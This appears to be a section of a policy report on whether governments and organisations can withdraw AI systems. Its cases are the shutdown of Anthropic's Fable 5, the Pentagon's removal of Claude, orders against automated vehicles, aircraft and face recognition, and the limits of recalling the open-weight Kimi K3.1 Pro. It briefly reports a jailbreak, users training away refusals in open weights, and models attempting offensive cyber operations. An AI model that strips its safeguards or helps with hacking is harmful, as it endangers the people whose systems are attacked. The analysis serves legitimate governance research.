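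*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered the authority plausible, depending on what the department was controlling. The regulations fit the model's weights best. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the provider's servers, so controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users. The department could instead claim to control dangerous outputs, such as information needed to build a cyberweapon, but it would then have to explain why it had also blocked harmless ones. The broadest reading covers any use of the model from abroad. Export law has not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software over the internet, which is why the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend it.

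Other lawyers were more sceptical. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter named the two models but no particular outputs, which weakens the argument based on dangerous outputs. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". These doubts did not delay the shutdown, because Anthropic complied with the order before arguing against it.

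Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The government had known about the release in advance. One source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had raised no objection, and an Anthropic source said in Axios' newsletter that the company had received explicit approval.

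Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay earlier that month. Rozenshtein likewise concluded that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government means to switch frontier models on and off. Executive Order 14,409, which Trump had signed days before, did not provide standards or a procedure.

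*The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary on the AI safety forum LessWrong, argues for the same reform on practical grounds. Safety advocates had often heard that a government would never take down a leading model. Now that one has, the commentary argues, people should work out how to do it well, since an unprepared government may do it anyway, and badly.

### A model in use for years

Less than eleven months after Trump's "We can't stop it" speech, his administration took one of the most capable models in the world offline in an evening. This disproves the general claim that attempts to halt AI already in use fail. It is much weaker evidence about AI that businesses have long depended on.

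Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few organisations could have built much on it by then. In Copilot, it was off for business customers unless an administrator enabled it. Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that must mostly refer to people who had access to it, since hardly any could have come to rely on it so soon.

Providers routinely retire old hosted models, so age alone does not make a model hard to withdraw. On March 31, 2026, GitHub announced that Claude Sonnet 4, then less than a year old, would leave Copilot on May 6, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the replacement. Anthropic had scheduled the retirement of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 for June 15, three days after the government's order. Customers can cope with these retirements because they know the date in advance and have a substitute to test.

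The difficult case is an old model that disappears without notice. Suppose an insurer has used one for three years to assess claims. It could still change the model's name in its software in minutes, but it would not know whether the new model would assess claims the same way. It would have to rerun old cases, correct the instructions it had written to suit the old model, and perhaps satisfy a regulator again. The insurer could do much of this before the switch if it had five weeks' notice, but with only five hours it would have to choose between using an untested model and halting the work, and it might no longer employ enough people to process the claims by hand.

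Customers also had substitutes only because the order was narrow. It named two models, so they could move to Opus 4.8 under the same contract and with almost the same code. An order against all of Anthropic's models would have sent them to other companies, which might not have had enough computing capacity for so many new users at once. An order against every model above some level of ability would have left only weaker ones. Customers' easy switch from Fable 5 is therefore not evidence that they could replace a whole provider, let alone all frontier models.

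A sudden shutdown can also make later shutdowns harder. Some customers turned to Chinese models in June, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries that depend on foreign AI to keep open-weight models in case they lose access. If governments use this power often or unpredictably, they will give more customers a reason to move to models that can't be shut down by an order to the provider.

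## The Pentagon's removal of Claude from military systems

In 2026 the US military spent about seven months removing Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, from its systems. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the government forced it offline in June, but the military had used Claude since 2024. Military intelligence staff relied on Claude in wartime, and contractors had built software around it. The removal is therefore the closest test so far of whether an organisation can remove deeply embedded AI that its users believe gives them an advantage.

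### How Claude entered classified systems

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks and was still the only one used there in March 2026, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

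Much of the military's use of Claude was through other companies' products. The most important was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which armed forces use to analyse intelligence and choose targets. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters in March that it relied on prompts and workflows (automated series of tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. To remove Claude, Palantir would have to connect a different model and rebuild parts of its own software.

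Anthropic could not have carried out this removal itself, so the Pentagon and its contractors had to do it. In the June suspension, Anthropic refused requests for Fable 5, but the California court found that the company had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model, and it could enforce its usage rules only by contract.

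### The contract dispute and the February order

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the two restrictions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

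In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published in mid-February, a senior official said that if the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, there would "have to be an orderly replacement". Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with one.

On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential. The California court later cited the inconsistency as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

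Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, writing, "We don't need it, we don't want it." Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation the same day, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts on the ground that its products could expose the military to spying or sabotage. The government had taken similar action against foreign companies such as China's Huawei, but apparently never before against an American one.

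### Six months' notice during a war

Hegseth allowed six months for the removal, until August 27. The war with Iran began the day after the announcement, and the military used Claude in it from the start. In early March, Tangermann's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It* described extensive use of Maven, which contains Claude, in the attacks on Iran. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis.

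On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The order included systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, as well as contractors' work for the Pentagon. Davies could grant exemptions, but only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The activity had to be critical to national security operations and have no viable alternative, and the unit requesting the exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

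Eleven days later, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving the Iran operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). So despite what Trump had written in February, the military did need Claude in March, at least until it had a replacement.

A gradual phase-out is a sensible way to replace a supplier, but it fits less well with the memo's warning of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", because the military kept using Claude during a war. Anthropic made a similar point in court, noting that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Davies issued a second, nearly identical memo on April 2 that no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

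### Finding and replacing Claude

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. Staff and contractors told Reuters in March that Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. One federal agency's chief information officer also planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. An official said people at the Pentagon were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

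The loss of Claude slowed some work. Staff who had used it to search large datasets went back to searching them by hand in Microsoft Excel, and developers stood to lose the AI agents they had made for sifting data. The military must certify a replacement system before it can run on classified networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, said this could take 12 to 18 months.

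Small companies moved much faster. Within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had cut back their use of Claude for defence work and begun to replace it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They depended on military contracts, so they had a strong reason to obey quickly, and they probably had much less to rebuild than Palantir did.

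Larger contractors might struggle even to find Claude. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application sends some of its work to an Anthropic model. The order also reached contractors slowly. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the Air Force did not issue its own version, less than a page long, until May 21. On July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them all by September 1.

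Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms at first, but after protests it added limits on surveillance much like those Anthropic had wanted. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems.

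### When the removal ended

On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that "about 90%" had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The figure is hard to interpret because Michael did not say whether it counted systems, users or amount of use. If it counted systems, the remaining 10% could have included some of the hardest to change.

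The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays the report for the South Korean news site iNews24 and attributes the delay in removing Claude to its presence in several systems. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) says nobody has explained the delay.

Maven is the best example of deep embedding in this case, and by Michael's account it did not delay the removal. He said in September that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". If that is right, Palantir replaced Claude and rebuilt the affected parts of its software well within the six months. But Michael may have overstated the progress. He had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, and the Pentagon was defending the ban in court at the time, so he had reasons to present the transition as quick and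 easy.

How late the Pentagon finished depends on which deadline applies. The BBC's report came more than five weeks after Hegseth's original deadline of August 27. But Breaking Defense found that Davies' first memo had moved the deadline to September 2 and his second had moved it to September 29, which would make the Pentagon at most about a week late. It still finished far sooner than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had thought it might take.

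### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one designation while it considered the case, saying it did not want to manage how the military obtains AI during a war. A California court had already blocked the government's wider ban. As MeriTalk explains, the two decisions together kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let other federal agencies continue using Claude. Trump's order to every agency therefore took full effect only at the Pentagon.

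On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government, and had imposed the penalties without giving the company a chance to respond. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The California court had rejected a different worry. Anthropic cannot switch Claude off inside a classified network, but a model it has trained to refuse certain tasks could still refuse them at a bad moment. The majority's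 reasoning also makes the military's dependence on the model a reason to remove it, since a refusal does more damage when an operation relies on the model.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

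If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not necessarily use Claude again. The California court noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. The dispute is over its designation of Anthropic as a security risk and the attached penalties, and the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without that designation. The Pentagon may also choose to return to Claude. In March some contractors were considering how to remove Claude so that they could restore it quickly, and in August the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's restricted model.

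### Other companies' AI took Claude's place

The Pentagon showed that a large organisation can remove an AI provider from systems it uses every day, even in wartime and against the wishes of many of its staff. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can withdraw AI once it is embedded and useful. But the Pentagon kept Claude running while it prepared other models, and it reserved exemptions for critical work that had no alternative. The case therefore does not show that the military could or would give up AI altogether. If anything, the care it took to avoid a gap suggests that it would be unwilling to do so.

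The removal also depended on rivals having models good enough to take over. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael is an interested party, and his account differs sharply from what staff and contractors told Reuters in March, though the rival models had improved in the meantime. Another official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. That comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models, because the official blamed the government's platform, which did not let users build agents or connect AI to their email.

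Michael said that, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", because the leading model changes so often. Having several suppliers should make it easier for the Pentagon to drop any one of them, as long as its contractors don't build their software around a single model again. The Pentagon's dependence on AI as a whole may still grow. One of the officials who spoke to Vincent now refuses to meet staff about a piece of work until they have run it through AI at least once.

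## Safety orders against automated vehicles, aircraft and face recognition

The Pentagon removed Claude from systems it controlled. Safety regulators usually have less control, because the products they want to stop belong to airlines, taxi companies, shops or private drivers. They have still stopped or restricted automated features in such products several times since 2019, in some cases after years of use.

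### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not trained on data, so few people would call it AI today, but AI products could share its flaw. According to Perez, the problem lay in how the software interacted with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process, so replacing a broken part would not have solved it.

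China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 11, and the European regulator did so on March 12. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still maintained that it had no basis for a grounding. It reversed its position a day later, after President Trump called for an emergency order, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

Federal law lets the FAA issue orders that take effect immediately when it finds an emergency in air safety. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA's grounding order, cited new evidence from the wreckage and from satellite tracking. That evidence pointed only to "the possibility of a shared cause", but the FAA grounded every MAX before anyone had established the cause. The order barred American airlines from flying the plane anywhere and barred everyone else from flying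 it in the United States. Planes already in the air could land but not take off again. Airlines could get permits to move empty planes for storage or repairs. An airline that disobeyed the order could lose its certificate to operate.

The order grounding the 737 MAX had no end date. The FAA spent 20 months reviewing the flight control system and lifted the order on November 18, 2020. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), planes already in the US fleet needed corrective work "before further flight", and their airlines had to train pilots on the changes and carry out maintenance.

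In 2013 the FAA had grounded another Boeing model, the 787, after two battery incidents, and let airlines fly it again once they had modified the battery system. Perez points out that neither model had to stay grounded until the accident investigation was complete. Airlines had to show they had removed the danger. This is a practical test for a conditional return to service, because a full investigation can take years.

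The grounding was expensive for Boeing. When it ended, the company had about 450 finished jets it had been unable to deliver, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020). But passengers could travel on other aircraft during the grounding, and Boeing resumed deliveries afterward. Grounding every plane with automated flight controls would have halted most air travel.

### Cruise's driverless taxis

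Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of October 2, 2023, another car hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

The next day, Cruise showed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a video of the crash. According to the DMV's suspension order (2023), the footage ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise said it had shared the material proactively.

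California requires a permit for driverless cars, and the DMV can suspend one immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. It suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash. The suspension covered driverless testing as well as the taxi service, because the DMV doubted that any of Cruise's driverless cars would respond safely when a pedestrian was hurt. The DMV also said that Cruise's failure to disclose the car's movement had made it harder to evaluate the cars. Cruise could demand a hearing, but that would not delay the suspension. Police could impound any car that kept driving under a suspended permit.

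California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no time limit on the suspension of Cruise's driverless permits. To end it, Cruise had to satisfy the department that it had corrected the problems. Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver. The order applied only in California, but Cruise then halted its driverless taxis nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. A California State Assembly paper lists Cruise as having lost both permits and describes Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, as the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in the state.

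### Tesla's recall by software update

Tesla's Autosteer steers the car, but the driver remains responsible and must keep both hands on the wheel. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, began investigating 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot, the package that includes Autosteer, was allegedly in use. It concentrated on 322 of them, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

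NHTSA can order a recall, but it pressed Tesla for a voluntary one. It was concerned that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing the feature. Tesla agreed to a recall on December 5, 2023, while "not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, some built as early as 2012.

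Tesla sent the fix over the air, so no owner had to bring in a car. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks. Tesla expected to start sending it around December 12. By May 2024 it had updated about 90% of the cars, and by January 2026 almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The investigation was the slow part, taking nearly 28 months, and Autosteer remained available throughout.

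The update may not have solved the problem. In April 2024, after further crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

### Waymo's recalls and the 2026 freeway ban

NHTSA has had similar doubts about one of Waymo's updates. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because some had driven past stopped school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrective software by November 17, 2025. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the deployment date Waymo gave (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

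Waymo has also had trouble with closed freeway lanes. After 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026, it kept its cars off freeways and recalled 3,871 of them, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. In November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The DMV cited three cars that had driven into restricted construction zones and another that had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic.

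Waymo paused interstate driving nationwide, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis over software that struggles with police directions* (The Daily Car News, 2026). Within days it filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo fixed the problem with police officers' hand signals by updating the software. It had no final fix for closed freeway lanes by late November, so its cars were staying off freeways, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

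The DMV's response was much narrower than in the Cruise case and let Waymo keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets. Waymo can plan routes that avoid freeways, so the DMV could address the danger without ending the service. California has also approved rules that allow even narrower stops. Emergency officials will be able to send a driverless fleet an electronic request to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

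### Deleting face-recognition models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has ordered companies to destroy AI models. It relies on a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices.

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC (2021) alleged that the company automatically switched on face recognition for most users, who could not turn it off, and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from its users' biometric information, which included their photos. The lawyers Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought this was the first FTC settlement to require a company to delete both improperly obtained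 data and what it had developed from that data.

Everalbum had closed the app in September 2020, before the order. It later changed its name to Paravision and went on selling face recognition to businesses and governments. Paravision stated in its compliance report that it had not used data from Ever's users to train the technology it sells. The order required the company to delete certain models but did not bar it from continuing in the same business.

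Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to identify suspected shoplifters. The FTC (2023) alleged that the system wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance in its stores or online shops for five years. It also gave the company 45 days to delete its face recognition photos and any models derived from them, and 60 days to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

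Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when it accepted the order. It closed its last stores in 2025, well before the ban was due to expire. The order is weak evidence that a regulator can halt face recognition while a business depends on it, because Rite Aid had stopped using the system years before the order.

Deletion orders are also hard to verify. An inspector can see whether a plane is on the ground and check whether an airline has modified it. But a model is a set of files that someone can copy in minutes without leaving any sign in the original, so even if an inspector finds no model on a company's servers, a copy may exist elsewhere. Perez adds that further training can make a model derived from the original difficult to recognise. For example, a company could continue training a forbidden model on lawfully obtained photos and sell the result under a new name. Customers would see only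 whether it matched faces correctly, which reveals very little about the photos used to train it.

Both orders therefore relied on the companies' statements, sworn under penalty of perjury. To check Everalbum's, the FTC could demand records, interview staff and pose as a customer. These powers make lying riskier, and a former employee might report a hidden copy, but the FTC still can't prove that no copy exists.

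### From full withdrawal to a changed feature

The five earlier orders differ greatly in how much they stopped and how quickly they came.

| Order | What stopped | What carried on | When the order came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Passenger flights on every plane of the type | Flights on other aircraft | Three days after the second crash |
| Cruise, 2023 | All its driverless cars in California | Tests with a safety driver | 22 days after the crash |
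| Tesla, 2023 | Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed attention checks | Autosteer for other drivers, and all the cars | Nearly 28 months after the investigation began |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Models built from users' photos | The company's other face recognition | About seven months after the app closed |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Face recognition for surveillance in shops | The rest of the business | More than three years after Rite Aid stopped using it |

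A regulator can choose a restriction like Tesla's only if the product works without the feature, or with less of it. A Tesla still drives when Autosteer is off. If an AI system does the whole job, as in a driverless taxi, a restriction has to limit where or when the product operates, as the freeway ban does.

Software updates make some embedded AI easier to change than older products. Owners have to take a car with a faulty airbag to a garage, and many never do. Tesla changed a feature in more than 1.8 million cars, some of them years old, in under five months without any garage visits. This worked because Tesla was still connected to the cars and was willing to send the update. Rite Aid had no such connection to the outside companies that held its photos and models, so it could only instruct them to delete their copies and ask for written confirmation.

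Even when a product can be fixed by a software update, it takes time to work out what to change and whether the change is safe. Boeing's remedy for the MAX also included new software, but the plane was grounded for 20 months, mostly because engineers and regulators had to develop and test the whole set of changes. Tesla and Waymo installed their updates much sooner, and NHTSA later questioned whether both companies' updates had worked.

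### Licences and registers came first

These cases show that regulators can stop automated products after years of use, but the regulators had records and legal powers in place before anything went wrong. Every airliner has a registration number, and every airline needs the FAA's approval to operate. Cruise needed a permit to run driverless cars, so the DMV knew whom to contact and could take the permit away. Carmakers keep records of which vehicles they have built and must by law report safety defects.

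Permits also let regulators demand evidence before deployment. Under rules California approved in April 2026, a company must test driverless cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before deploying them. It must also submit a structured argument that the cars are safe (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If a crash casts doubt on that argument, the regulator can suspend the permit, and the company then has to show that its cars are safe.

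The FTC had no such advantages over face recognition, because shops did not need a licence to use it and no register listed the shops that used it. The agency had to discover the practice, investigate it and negotiate a settlement, and by then Rite Aid had used the system for eight years and abandoned it. This difference probably explains much of why some regulators acted faster than others, although the crashes also made the need for action far more obvious than a wrongly accused shopper did.

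Most uses of general-purpose AI models are closer to the FTC's cases. A company can usually build such a model into its product without a permit, and US regulators have no list of the products that contain a particular model. Even the Pentagon's contractors, who had orders to remove Claude, could not always tell which of their applications used it.

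## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of recalling a downloadable model

Open-weight models are the strongest case for the claim that AI cannot be stopped. When the US government wanted Claude Fable 5 offline, it could send an order to a company able to switch the model off. The maker of an open-weight model might be unable to carry out the same order, because other people hold copies.

The case has become stronger as downloadable models have caught up with hosted ones. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By Moonshot's count, the model scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. K3.1 Pro does less well on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' sessions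 go, placing first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

### What a download gives away

Moonshot put the model's files on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes short commands for running the model with standard software. Once someone downloads the files, the model runs on their own computer and does not need an internet connection, so Moonshot cannot see or refuse their requests.

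Users can also alter the model. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Forkast said users could quickly remove the safeguards from the previous model, Kimi K3. Some users may not have needed to remove them, since British and American government testers found that the safeguards did not prevent K3 from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to the US standards agency NIST.

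The developer also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. After Amazon reported a jailbreak, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that applied to every user. Moonshot could publish a corrected K3.1 Pro, but anyone who preferred the original could keep using it.

Deleting the original file does little, because copies appear under other names. A Hugging Face user called DD54, for example, has a page offering a copy of Kimi K3. The popular image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available after its developer took it down. Runway, an American company, had published the model in 2022. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of web images from which the model's training data came, included child sexual abuse material. Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for the model in August 2024 without a public explanation.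 Programs that fetched the file from that page stopped working until someone changed the address, but other users kept a copy available on Hugging Face.

### Removing hacking data before release

Moonshot made its most important safety decision about K3.1 Pro while it still had the only copy. The company had noticed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rising steadily during the later stages of training. According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot attributed the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming work.

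It then compared the released version with one trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81.0%. K3 had succeeded on 33.3%.

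The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement, since understanding complicated code well enough to repair it also helps a model break it. Someone with a private copy can also make far more than three attempts at a target without a provider noticing.

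Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. By this standard, the level of hacking ability that Moonshot considers acceptable to publish will rise as the best hosted models improve. The comparison is also uneven, because equal ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in a hosted one, whose provider can watch for attacks and ban the attacker.

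A better argument for Moonshot's choice is that withholding K3.1 Pro might have changed little. By the company's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also open-weight, scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker who wanted a model for hacking could already download a slightly stronger one.

A mistake made before release matters more for an open-weight model because its developer can't correct it afterwards. If Anthropic underestimates what a hosted model can do, it can end the harm by adding a safeguard or withdrawing the model, but a similar mistake by Moonshot about K3.1 Pro would last as long as people keep copies. It therefore makes sense to ask for more evidence of safety before an open-weight model is released, and to test what the model can do after someone has tampered with it. Filtering the training data has an advantage here over training the model to refuse, because restoring a missing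 skill means supplying the training material that Moonshot left out, while undoing a refusal only means changing the model's behaviour. But it is not clear how hard restoring the skill would be for K3.1 Pro, which kept most of it.

Moonshot also released the model in two steps. It offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API in October and promised the weights by November 4, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. For about 12 days, outsiders could try the model while Moonshot could still decide not to release the weights. That is very little time for a serious safety evaluation, but a developer or regulator could extend such a period.

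Governments can also act at this stage. A week before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The proposal may have given Moonshot another reason to be careful.

### Hosts, app stores and businesses

Publishing weights makes a model available to anyone with suitable computers, but few people have computers that can run K3.1 Pro. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At the usual two bytes each, they occupy 5.6 terabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, which is still far too much for a home computer's graphics card. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the compressed model would take at least 18 of them.

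Most people who use K3.1 Pro will therefore use it as a hosted model, run for them by a company such as Moonshot or a cloud provider that rents out the necessary chips. An authority can order that company to stop. An app store can also drop an app built on the model, as happened to DeepSeek's app in Italy in January 2025, although this does not affect people who use a website or run the model themselves.

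Hosting sites have some influence too. If Hugging Face deleted every copy of K3.1 Pro it could find, people could still share the files elsewhere, but trustworthy copies would be harder to get. K3.1 Pro is also several terabytes, so it is much more awkward to share than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which takes up a few gigabytes and runs on an ordinary gaming computer.

A government could forbid businesses to use the model. Banks and insurers keep records, undergo audits and have a lot to lose, so most would probably obey. The defence start-ups that began replacing Claude within days of the Pentagon's ban were protecting their contracts, and a company that had downloaded its model would have the same motive. An inspector might have trouble proving that a company had kept a copy, but the company would struggle to hide a service it sold to thousands of customers.

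These controls work best on the people who are least likely to misuse the model. A ban would remove K3.1 Pro from insurers but leave it with a criminal group that had bought or rented a few dozen chips. Whether the ban succeeds depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If a model gives bad medical advice or discriminates against job applicants, most of the harm comes from widespread ordinary use, so a ban on commercial use would prevent most of it. The same ban would do much less about a model that helps people break into computers, because a few users can do most of the damage.

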